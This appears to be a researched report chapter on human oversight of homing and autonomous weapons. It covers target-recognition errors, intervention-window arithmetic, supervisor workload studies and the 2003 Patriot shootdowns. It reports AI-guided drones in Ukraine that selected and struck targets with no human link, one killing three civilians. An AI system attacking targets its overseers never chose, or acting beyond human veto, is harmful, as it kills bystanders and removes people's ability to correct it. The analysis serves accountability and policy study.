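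The crew may have to judge the situation by sound alone. UNIDIR says that acoustic signatures can already distinguish enemy warships from protected vessels with a high degree of certainty on the high seas, but it is less sure about congested waters. A ship's signature also changes as parts wear out or are replaced, so the catalogue of signatures needs constant updating. Even a correct match identifies only the ship and does not show that its crew are trying to surrender, or that a small boat full of survivors is alongside.

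A submarine's crew can sometimes check a ship's identity by eye as well as by ear, but they have to be near the surface and within sight of the target. In March 2026, an American submarine sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena off Sri Lanka, killing at least 87 of the frigate's crew, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon released infrared video of the explosion filmed through the submarine's mast, as TWZ's *U.S. Submarine Sinks Iranian Warship In The Indian Ocean* reported.

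Seeing the frigate does not tell the crew what the torpedo will do. US officials told CBS News that the submarine fired two Mk 48s and that the first missed, according to Defensemirror.com's *U.S. Navy’s USS Charlotte Los Angeles-class Submarine Sank Iranian Warship* (2026). If a merchant ship had been nearby, the crew could have seen both vessels clearly through the mast but would still have needed data from the torpedo to know which one it was following.

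## How do homing weapons pick the wrong target, and what does learned recognition change?

A homing weapon can hit the wrong ship even when every part works as designed. An older anti-ship missile steers towards a radar echo that fits rules its designers wrote, such as a preference for large echoes. Those rules can't distinguish an aircraft carrier from a container ship with a similar echo.

### Two missiles that followed their rules

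On May 25, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British carrier group. Both hit the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, and twelve people on board died. According to the British government's explanation in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the Atlantic Conveyor, which was at the edge of the area they were searching.

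The website *Atlantic Conveyor* reconstructs the attack in more detail from research by Gordon Brooks. The pilots saw one small radar contact with two large ones behind it. They chose the largest, probably the carrier HMS Hermes, then launched and turned for home. Hermes fired radar decoys and turned its bow towards the missiles to give a smaller echo. Meanwhile, an order from Hermes, probably garbled, turned the container ship Atlantic Conveyor almost side-on. When the missiles had rejected the decoys and searched again, the Atlantic Conveyor probably gave the larger echo.

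The pilots could not have intervened, because the Exocet was fire-and-forget and they were already flying away when the missiles' seekers came on. Only the British crews could still affect which ship was hit, and they had about three minutes. The Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military helicopters and cluster bombs, so it was the wrong target mainly because the pilots had aimed at a carrier. But the missiles would also have hit a container ship carrying only civilian cargo.

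In the Taiwanese case, nobody had chosen a real target. On July 1, 2016, a patrol vessel in port at Zuoying accidentally fired a supersonic Hsiung Feng III missile during a drill. A defence ministry source told Defense News (2016) that a crew member had switched from simulation to combat mode and given the missile a simulated target 40 nautical miles away. The missile uses its own radar to home in on a target at the end of its flight. According to *Hsiung Feng III*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, a Taiwanese vice admiral said that the missile tracked a fishing boat and hit it directly. Pan's *Fisherman killed in missile mishap* identifies the boat as the Hsiang Li Sheng and reports that its captain, Huang Wen-chung, was killed. Three others were injured, although the missile did not explode.

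A self-destruct command might have saved Huang. The crew could have sent it without seeing the fishing boat, because an accidental launch is reason enough to destroy a missile. But Liberty Times reported that the ministry fitted self-destruct mechanisms only for formal exercises, and this was not one. The sergeant who fired the missile had no superior present, according to Central News Agency's *Soldier fires missile without any supervisors present* (2016). Even with the mechanism fitted, the crew would have had less than four minutes to use it, since a supersonic missile covers 40 nautical miles in that time.

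### How a model learns to recognise a target

A rule such as "take the largest echo in this area" is crude, but engineers can read it and work out when it will fail. *Learned target recognition* can be much better at telling kinds of object apart, but its failures are harder to foresee because nobody writes its rules.

To train a recognition system, developers label pictures of objects such as tanks, trucks and buses, then adjust a model until its answers mostly match the labels. Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), describes systems trained on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". Because the system derives its own rules from these examples, it can cope with situations that nobody planned for. Kramer notes that this also means no one can fully predict what it will do.

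The model usually gives each object it finds a *confidence score* between 0 and 1 for the classes it knows. Designers or users set a *threshold*, perhaps 0.8. The software ignores objects that score below the threshold and reports those above it as detections, which an autonomous weapon may attack. Raising the threshold makes the weapon miss more real targets, while lowering it makes the weapon flag more things that are not targets.

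A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only for objects and conditions like those in the training examples, and not always even then. A model trained on clean tanks in summer may give a low score to a tank under snow and branches. If the training examples included no tractors, the model can only score a tractor against the classes it has, and "tank" may still get a high score. Enemies also have good reason to create such mismatches with camouflage and decoys. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) lists both unpredictable conditions and deliberate deception among the ways that systems which learn from experience can fail.

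### How an accurate model can be wrong most of the time

The number of similar objects in the area also matters. In an invented example, a drone searches a district that contains 10 mobile rocket launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks of about the same size and shape. Its model recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and flags 5 per cent of the trucks as launchers.

It therefore flags 9 launchers and 50 trucks, and only about 15 per cent of its detections are correct. If the drone attacks one of these 59 vehicles at random, it is more than five times as likely to hit a civilian truck as a launcher.

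| Search | Launchers present | Civilian trucks present | Launchers flagged | Trucks flagged | Detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | 10 | 1,000 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| District, higher threshold | 10 | 1,000 | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Military depot, original threshold | 10 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The higher threshold in this example removes four-fifths of the false detections, but most of the remaining detections are still false, and the drone misses four launchers out of ten. Sending the drone to a military depot helps far more, even with the same model. The person who decides where a weapon may search can therefore affect its accuracy more than the person who sets the threshold.

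Tests can hide the problem. If the developers had tested the model on equal numbers of launchers and trucks, about 95 per cent of its detections would have been right, and an operator who had heard that figure would trust its detections in the district too much. Errors may also cluster. If the software mistakes a truck with a folded crane for a launcher, it may flag every such truck in the district, and every drone with the same software may do the same. Devitt similarly points out that a fault in one system could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies.

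### Three tasks for the same software

How much a recognition error matters depends on what the person has already decided. The same camera and computer can do three different jobs.

**Holding a lock.** In *last-mile guidance*, a person marks an object on the screen and the software keeps the weapon on it. Drone makers added this mainly because jamming so often cuts the operator's link before impact. The software may not need to identify the object, only to track where it moves. If tracking fails, the weapon may follow something beside the marked object instead.

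**Finding a selected target again.** A person has chosen a particular ship or vehicle, but the weapon has to find it after a period without seeing it. The missile in the shipping lane has this task, as does LRASM when it locates the ship that people chose before launch. The likely error is substitution, such as when the software correctly recognises a frigate's class but picks the wrong ship of that class.

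When a weapon searches for a class of target, a person specifies an area and a kind of object, and the software picks the individual target, which makes the weapon autonomous. Even when the software identifies the class correctly, it can attack something that nobody would have chosen, such as a military truck full of wounded soldiers.

Nobody can tell from a distance whether a drone is holding a lock or choosing its own target, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* points out.

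### What soldiers in Ukraine report

Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that AI-assisted targeting often fails in cluttered surroundings. Trees can confuse the software, and it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check automatic target locks. Checking works while the picture still reaches them and the drone has not begun its dive.

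Homing software sometimes fails after locking on to the right target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. An operator who had correctly identified the vehicle would have had very little time to intervene.

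These reports show how the software can fail, but neither gives an error rate, and combat footage usually comes from people who choose what to publish. The technology has also been changing quickly. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called it "raw" and said the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War. By September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was running tests in which each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls, Hindustan Times reported.

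### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, about six small fixed-wing Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. One drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, according to Hindustan Times.

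Kramer spoke to drone experts, Ukrainian military commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that the drone's software selected what to hit at the petrol station, most likely propane tanks. The operators had chosen that particular station, so Hindustan Times's statement that they designated no target seems right only about the tanks.

Some of the evidence for this conclusion is much stronger than the rest. The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for communicating with an operator, which shows that nobody was flying them. But *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone on a pre-programmed route needs no antenna either. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which can run recognition software. These computers also held pictures of the terrain for navigation,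 so finding one does not prove that a drone chose its own target.

The strongest evidence is the code on the drone's computer, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials said they could read what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, but outsiders cannot check this. New York Times reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the newspaper's article.

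Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The drone hit a wall, and nobody has shown whether its software had correctly found the tanks, so it is unclear whether misrecognition caused the strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, said the software had been trained in virtual reality. If so, real streets may have differed from its training examples in ways its developers never checked.

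A pilot with a video link might have seen the wall, or the people beside it, but might not have called off the attack. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, so the pilot's orders might have been to hit the station anyway. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". They had also selected a petrol station in a city, where they could expect people to be nearby.

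### The trial near Bakhmut

An earlier trial reportedly killed soldiers. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years before. According to Главком's Ukrainian news report *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which they were to attack whatever their recognition software found in a set area.

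The drones had no link, so nobody could watch or stop them. Piloted drones went to inspect the area afterwards. Kokhanovskyy described the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The soldiers' names do not appear in any of the accounts.

The evidence is thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. According to another Ukrainian report, Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, Kokhanovskyy said he was not at the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that there is no video of the attack and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. The piloted drones could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but on an active front something else might have caused the deaths and damage. They also could not show what the soldiers had been doing when the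 attacking drones found them, including whether any were wounded or trying to surrender.

Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the subject, because he builds autonomous systems and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). He said the trial was a one-off that Ukraine never extended.

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that neither side in the war had used AI drones at scale, which is compatible with a few trials. It also wrote that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets. That is now out of date as a general statement, and the institute mentioned in the same analysis a Russian drone that reportedly selected its own targets and needed no approval to strike.

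Before these reports, the best-known suspected case was in Libya, where a 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously. Главком notes that nobody confirmed a death there. Unless the investigators in Zaporizhzhia and Kokhanovskyy are both wrong, a drone has now killed a person after choosing its own target. More cases may follow, since Ukraine is also testing such systems in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza reported no known deaths from those tests.

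### What an operator would need to see

Recognition software often displays its result as a box around an object, with a label and perhaps a score. If the seeker in the shipping lane picks up a tanker and the operator's screen shows a box marked "warship, 0.93", the operator knows the software's classification but has very little basis for disputing it.

The seeker's picture would help more if it extended beyond the box, because the ferry may be just outside. Knowing that "tanker" had scored 0.90 would also help, because the identification would then look much less secure. The operator should know whether the model had ever been tested on ships at that angle and in that weather. Devitt argues, on design grounds rather than from an experiment with operators, that such systems should report their uncertainty and ignorance as well as their confidence.

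Even a well-supported "warship" label does not show that the object is the warship the commander selected. To check that, the operator needs to connect the object in the box to the selected ship, for example by comparing its position with the patrol aircraft's track of that ship. The aircraft is also useful because it does not depend on the missile's sensor. If the only picture available makes a puddle look like a vehicle, the operator may make the same mistake as the software.

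Devitt describes a drone that normally combines its own visual recognition with a human operator and outside surveillance. She suggests that if it loses communications and must rely on its own recognition alone, there may no longer be sufficient grounds to attack, and it may have to withdraw. The drones at Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut relied on their own recognition from the start. They sent back no picture, so people could question their target recognition only before launch, by asking how many things in the area the software might mistake for its target and how often it had done so in similar places.

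## How much time does a person have to intervene?

An override has to fit into the *intervention window*, the time left for human judgement after subtracting the delays in the link and in the weapon's response:

window = distance to target ÷ speed − (picture delay + order delay + response delay)

The picture delay is the time a sensor's picture takes to reach the operator, and the order delay is the time the operator's command takes to reach the weapon. The response delay is the time the weapon then needs to turn far enough to miss whatever it was about to hit. The relevant distance is the distance remaining when a sensor first picks up evidence of the mistake, because nobody had a reason to stop the weapon before then, even if it had been flying for an hour.

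### Four worked examples

The figures below are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any fielded system. Each weapon has a total delay of ten seconds, for instance two for the picture to reach the operator, two for the order to reach the weapon and six for the weapon to turn.

| Weapon | Distance | Speed | Time to impact | Window | Distance covered during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
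| Subsonic missile | 12 km | 240 m/s | 50 s | 40 s | 2.4 km |
| Supersonic missile | 12 km | 900 m/s | 13 s | 3 s | 9 km |
| Torpedo | 2 km | 25 m/s | 80 s | 70 s | 250 m |
| Drone | 500 m | 28 m/s | 18 s | 8 s | 280 m |

If evidence of a mistake first appears when the weapon is closer to its target than the distance in the last column, even an instant decision comes too late. For the supersonic missile, that distance is 9 kilometres, which leaves three-quarters of the approach still to fly.

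Five more seconds of delay would cut the drone's window from eight seconds to three and leave the supersonic missile with none, while the torpedo's crew would still have 65 seconds. The torpedo's window depends more on how the target moves. If a frigate runs directly away at 10 metres a second, about 20 knots, the torpedo closes at 15 metres a second and the window grows to about two minutes. If the frigate heads straight towards the torpedo at the same speed, the window shrinks to 47 seconds.

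Within the window, a person has to notice the problem, work out what it means, decide what to do and enter a command. If these steps take five, ten, ten and five seconds, they fit into the subsonic missile's window with ten seconds to spare. An operator who needs a commander's permission has to request and receive it in those ten seconds. Three seconds is enough to press a button that the operator was already thinking of pressing, but not to do much else. A drone pilot who is already watching the video and steering can skip some of the steps, so eight seconds may be enough to swerve away from a person who steps into view, though probably not to work out who the person is.

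In 2003, American Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft. The system's automatic mode gave operators about 15 seconds to veto a decision to fire. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan judge that this was too little time to deal with false targets on the radar or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly.

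### Four missiles and one supervisor

If four of the subsonic missiles approach different ships at the same time under one supervisor, all four windows open together and close 40 seconds later. If it takes 15 seconds to check that a missile is following the right ship, the supervisor finishes the second check after 30 seconds and the third after 45, which is five seconds too late. If the first missile is following a tanker and stopping it takes 30 seconds, the supervisor does not have time to check a second one. Under veto control, the unchecked missiles hit whatever they are following.

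Spacing the missiles out would help a great deal. If they arrive 15 seconds apart, the supervisor can check all four, even if the first takes 30 seconds. But navies have good reason to make missiles arrive together, because a ship's defences may then be unable to stop them all.

This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes the supervisor starts at once and loses no time switching between missiles. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured how people lose time in practice. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Most were serving officers or cadets, and none had operated drones on real missions. They rerouted the drones when plans changed and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons themselves.

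A drone that needed help could wait for three reasons. Most of the delay came before the operator noticed the problem, which took 264 seconds on average. Working on the problem took an average of 81.5 seconds. The wait while the operator was busy with another drone, which is the delay the four-missile arithmetic describes, was the shortest at 35 seconds.

One version of the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. This spared operators much of the routine work, but they still overlooked problems. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their estimate of how many drones one person could handle fell by 36 per cent for this version and by up to 67 per cent for the others.

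Another version warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed immediate help.

These times do not translate directly into seconds of a missile's flight, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and planning a new route is harder than ordering an abort. The differences between versions are also uncertain, since only three people used each one. But a large share of the time was lost because problems went unnoticed. That is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on a supervisor to step in, because the time to intervene can run out before the supervisor looks at the right screen.

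### How many Tomahawks can one person control?

Tomahawk controllers, by contrast, mostly decide which missile should go to a new target, and they may have minutes to do it. After early tests on paper, Cummings and Guerlain built a working simulation of the controller's screens to find out how many missiles one person could manage. One screen showed a map with every missile and target, and a bar showing times of launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other helped the controller choose a missile to redirect, and had a chat box for messages from superiors, other people and the missiles.

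Forty-two US Navy personnel took part, with about 14 assigned to supervise each number of missiles: 8, 12 or 16. The missiles flew themselves, so participants only had to monitor them and redirect them when needed. A new target appeared every four minutes in the slower sessions and every two minutes in the faster ones. The performance score combined how quickly people decided and how often they were right.

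Cummings and colleagues report that people with 16 missiles did significantly worse than people with 8 or 12. This happened whether new targets appeared quickly or slowly, which suggests that the number of missiles was a burden in itself. They point out that air traffic controllers also do worse with more than 16 aircraft, but call the missile results "somewhat narrowly scoped".

Cummings and Mitchell report that operators in several studies, including their own, did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. A supervisor who must catch a rare mistake therefore needs a good deal of spare time, and will look underused on most days. A navy trying to save on staff may be tempted to use that time by assigning the supervisor more missiles.

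It would be unwise to treat 12 missiles as a safe limit for a real crew. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 University of Virginia students with the same loads of 8, 12 and 16 missiles. The results did not confirm the earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Students may work differently from sailors, and an experiment with 42 participants could have missed a real effect.

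Jones and Guerlain confirmed that the decision matrix was useful. The matrix lists the available missiles down the side and the targets along the top. An empty cell means that the missile cannot reach the target, and a number shows how long the controller has left to send it there. The controller can therefore see which option will expire first without working it out from fuel and distance. In an example from Cummings and Guerlain, the three missiles that could reach a new target had six, nine and ten minutes left.

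Even the shortest of these is nine times as long as the subsonic missile's 40 seconds. A person who can manage 12 missiles with minutes to choose between them might not be able to supervise 12 seekers in the terminal phase. The matrix also shows how long a missile can still be useful against another target. A display for override would need a second clock for how long someone can still abort.

Software could speed up the decision by recommending a missile. In the earlier paper test, with 64 students, people decided significantly faster when the matrix ranked the options, but they were no more accurate overall. Deciding faster helps little if people save the time by checking less, which is one way automation bias can arise.

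### Messages that arrive at the wrong moment

Researchers included a chat box in the Tomahawk simulation to measure workload. A simulated superior asked questions such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, and the researchers timed the answers. They repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles came first and that answering these questions was the least important task. Many participants still answered every question before turning to an urgent new target.

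*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) examined whether answering chat messages affected people's performance when retargeting missiles. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after an alert that a missile needed a new target. They had lower overall scores, but the correlation was modest (−0.292) and accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores. Cummings had not planned the analysis in advance and calls it exploratory. It also can't show that chat caused the poor scores, since people who were already struggling may have turned to chat because it was easier.

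The result is still plausible. Near the end of a flight, ten seconds would take up a quarter of the subsonic missile's window and more than all of the drone's.

Turning the chat off could make the operator miss an urgent message. US Navy ships relied heavily on chat in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a warning that a ferry is close to the target might arrive in the same box as a routine question about fuel. Cummings suggests software that sorts messages and holds the less urgent ones until the operator is free. But if the software failed to recognise the ferry warning as urgent and held it for 40 seconds, the operator would be better off with the interruptions.

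The chat box was also meant to measure how well people understood the situation, based on whether they answered its questions correctly. Heavier workloads made no significant difference on this measure, although Cummings and colleagues report that awareness fell with 16 missiles. Cummings suspects that the questions were not sensitive enough, or that the chat itself made some people lose track of the situation.

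### What the simulations leave out

Participants in these experiments assigned missiles to targets, rerouted drones and answered questions. None were asked to stop a missile that was about to hit civilians. They knew they were in a test and had something to do every few minutes. A real controller might go months without seeing a wrong target and then have 40 seconds to recognise one. Fear of killing someone, or of aborting an important attack by mistake, could make the controller quicker or slower than the participants, and a simulation can't show which.

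Real equipment may also perform worse than simulated equipment. *Tomahawk Missile and Tomahawk Command and Control System*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office covering fiscal year 2006, found that the Navy had not yet demonstrated the improvements in communications bandwidth and operator training that the system needed to reach its full potential. Unlike participants in the laboratory, who can send an order at any time, a crew may have to wait for the communications link.

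Experiments with other weapons gave different limits. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews estimates that one person could control 12 Tomahawks, eight munitions that search an area, or about five combat drones. The estimate for search munitions assumed that they would find targets and divide the work among themselves, which no operational weapon could do at the time. The estimates are hard to compare because researchers meant different things by "control", and the software did much more of the work in some experiments than in others. Today's weapons can do more by themselves, so one person might be able to launch and direct more of them without being able to check more of their targets.

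The same review describes experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, in which approval control gave better performance and awareness than veto control. But approval control gives people more to do, and their performance can fall sharply under a heavy workload. A supervisor may do well with approval control over one missile but be unable to answer a dozen in time. If missiles break off when they get no answer, some will be wasted, and commanders may not accept that for long.

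### Steering a missile away from civilians

On September 9, 2015, an American-led coalition drone released a weapon at an Islamic State checkpoint near Shaddadi in Syria. A motorcycle then approached the checkpoint. The crew steered the weapon into an empty field nearby, according to a US Department of Defense statement quoted in the BBC's *How "shift cold" works*.

"Shift cold" is the American military's informal name for diverting a guided weapon to a harmless place after release. Just Security explains that crews usually do it with laser-guided weapons. The weapon's flight may last from less than 30 seconds to more than a minute. A longer flight gives civilians more time to enter the target area, but it also gives the crew more time to react.

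TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014) describes an Israeli military video in which a crew appears to divert a missile from a suspected militant in Gaza because civilians entered the area after launch. Ynet News' *IDF releases footage* reports another Gaza strike in which the Israeli military said it diverted a munition when it saw civilians gathering near the target. The military said it could not cancel the munition after launch, so the only remaining override was to divert it, which required somewhere else for it to land.

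These cases show that a person can notice a change and redirect a weapon within its last minute of flight, but not how often this works, because the accounts come from the armed forces involved, which have a reason to publicise their successes.

Crews do not always intervene in time. According to the Ministry of Defence's account in BBC's *Syria war*, a British Reaper drone fired at an Islamic State vehicle in eastern Syria on March 26, 2018, and killed a civilian on a motorbike who had crossed the target area at the last minute. The monitoring group Airwars, which investigated the strike with the Guardian, reported major flaws in the ministry's account. If the ministry is right, the crew faced much the same problem as the crew at Shaddadi, and the two cases may have differed by only a few seconds.

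Bryant, a sensor operator on American drones, describes one such case in an extract in The Dish's *Infrared Ghosts* (2013). He was holding a laser on a building when, about six seconds before impact, a figure that looked like a small child ran round the corner. He froze, and the missile hit. With the ten-second delay in the worked examples, it would already have been too late to intervene when the figure appeared. Even with a much shorter delay, he would have had only a few seconds to recognise a child in a blurred infrared image, decide what to do and find a safe place for the missile.

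Under American doctrine, according to Just Security, diversion after launch is "a procedure of last resort", and planners should not present it to decision-makers as a way to reduce civilian harm. This is sensible, because a commander who expects the crew to divert the missile if anyone appears may approve a strike on a busier street.

### What those crews had

The crew at Shaddadi had one weapon in the air and a live picture of the place it was about to hit. Each British Reaper has a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, according to Forces News' *Royal Air Force Reaper MQ-9A on Operation Shader*. One of them can watch the target while another checks the surroundings or talks to a headquarters. The person supervising four missiles in the example has to do all of this alone for each one.

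A drone crew has often been watching the place since before launch. On February 25, 2025, a Reaper crew tracked a man in north-west Syria until he was alone and on foot, then fired, according to the British government's *RAF air strikes in Iraq and Syria* (2025). Because the crew knows what the scene looked like a minute earlier, a new arrival stands out. The operator of an anti-ship missile may not get a picture from the seeker until the terminal phase begins, and then has to both understand the scene and spot anything wrong with it.

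With laser guidance, the crew also knows what the missile is heading for, because it follows their laser. They can divert it by pointing the laser elsewhere. If a missile has found a ship with its own seeker, the operator has to find out which ship it is before deciding whether to intervene.

The crew also needs a safe place to send the weapon, such as the field at Shaddadi. Just Security points out that planners can sometimes choose such a place beforehand, but that doing so is much harder in a hurried attack or in a city. A 2,000-pound bomb has to land much farther from bystanders than a small missile does.

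Finally, someone who understands what the target is worth must have the authority to give it up. The aircrew at Shaddadi made the decision themselves. A Tomahawk controller who has to ask a distant headquarters may run out of time to intervene while waiting for an answer.

A crew that is able to divert a missile may not do so. Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009) examined six Israeli drone strikes in Gaza that killed 29 civilians, eight of them children. It said that operators could watch through the missiles' cameras until impact and divert the missiles if doubts arose. One missile hit men loading a truck outside a metal shop. The Israeli military first said the men were loading rockets, then conceded that the objects were oxygen tanks but maintained that four of the dead were Hamas operatives. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that they were. *Absolutely Wrong*, a rebuttal by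 the advocacy group NGO Monitor, called the case against Israel speculative and the report's technical claims unfounded or irrelevant.

If Human Rights Watch is right about the cameras, the operators at the metal shop had a live picture and a way to divert the missile. At Shaddadi, a motorcycle came into view and gave the crew a reason to act. But a crew that has mistaken oxygen tanks for rockets sees what it expects until the missile hits, so the picture gives it no reason to divert.

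## Do supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Software can mislabel a target, and a supervisor may accept the wrong label even with a working link and a minute to check it. One reason is automation bias. Another is *complacency*, which means checking a machine too little because it has usually been right.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. If the seeker's software labels a tanker in the shipping lane "warship" and the operator approves the attack, that is an error of commission. If the seeker drifts from the frigate to the tanker without an alert, and the operator is looking at another screen and fails to abort, that is an error of omission. Errors of commission are the main danger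 when the operator must approve an attack, and errors of omission are the main danger when the attack goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it.

Complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for a person's attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

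Cummings warned in 2004 that automation bias is especially troublesome when people have many options and little time, which fairly describes redirecting missiles during a strike. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites an experiment in which 40 people watched gauges and did a tracking task with the help of an automated aid. Thirty-nine of them made errors of commission, following the aid when it was wrong, although there were signs of the mistake and they could have checked.

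### How Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Army asked the US Army Research Laboratory to find out what had gone wrong. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that the system had only 11 engagements, including these two.

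Patriot can fire in semi-automatic mode, which is approval control, or automatic mode, which is veto control. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are much easier to mistake for one another.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system, then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly, and says the paper had no effect.

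Patriot classified the Tornado, the first of the two aircraft hit, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, and the rules allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The battery that hit the F-18 was in automatic mode, so they presumably mean the Tornado. If so, requiring human approval did not prevent the mistake, because the operator approved the engagement.

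Commanders now wanted a second check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned them to ready. Electromagnetic interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, its seeker came on, found no missile and homed on the F-18.

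Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight. One crew did not do so after firing on an aircraft that their equipment had shown as a ballistic missile. An Army board of inquiry decided that there had been enough evidence to abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain they had fired on an aircraft, and thinks they had no reason to abort.

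### Why the crews did not intervene

Hawley argues that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. Training consisted largely of rote drills, which got people certified quickly but gave them little practice with ambiguous cases. Their commanders encouraged them to trust the system without question. They also had very little time to veto a shot, ten seconds according to Cummings and 15 according to Cummings's later review with Mitchell and Sheridan.

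Long quiet shifts made mistakes even harder to catch. Michael Vane, the general in charge of air defence training, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has done nothing for hours may spend the ten or fifteen seconds available working out what is happening, and have no time left to decide whether to stop it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

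Hawley had predicted trouble, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Army's own board also criticised the rote drills. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays and software. Better crews might have caught the errors, but their radar would still have shown a missile where there was none.

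After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. That was lucky, because a battery often has too little time to ask another service for permission before a missile lands.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, has nearly the same functions as Patriot. Crews can identify radar contacts by hand or let the software do it, and the system can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute the difference between the two systems to the services that run them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a contact, even when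 the system could do it. A Navy training manual from 1991 warns sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe may be faulty.

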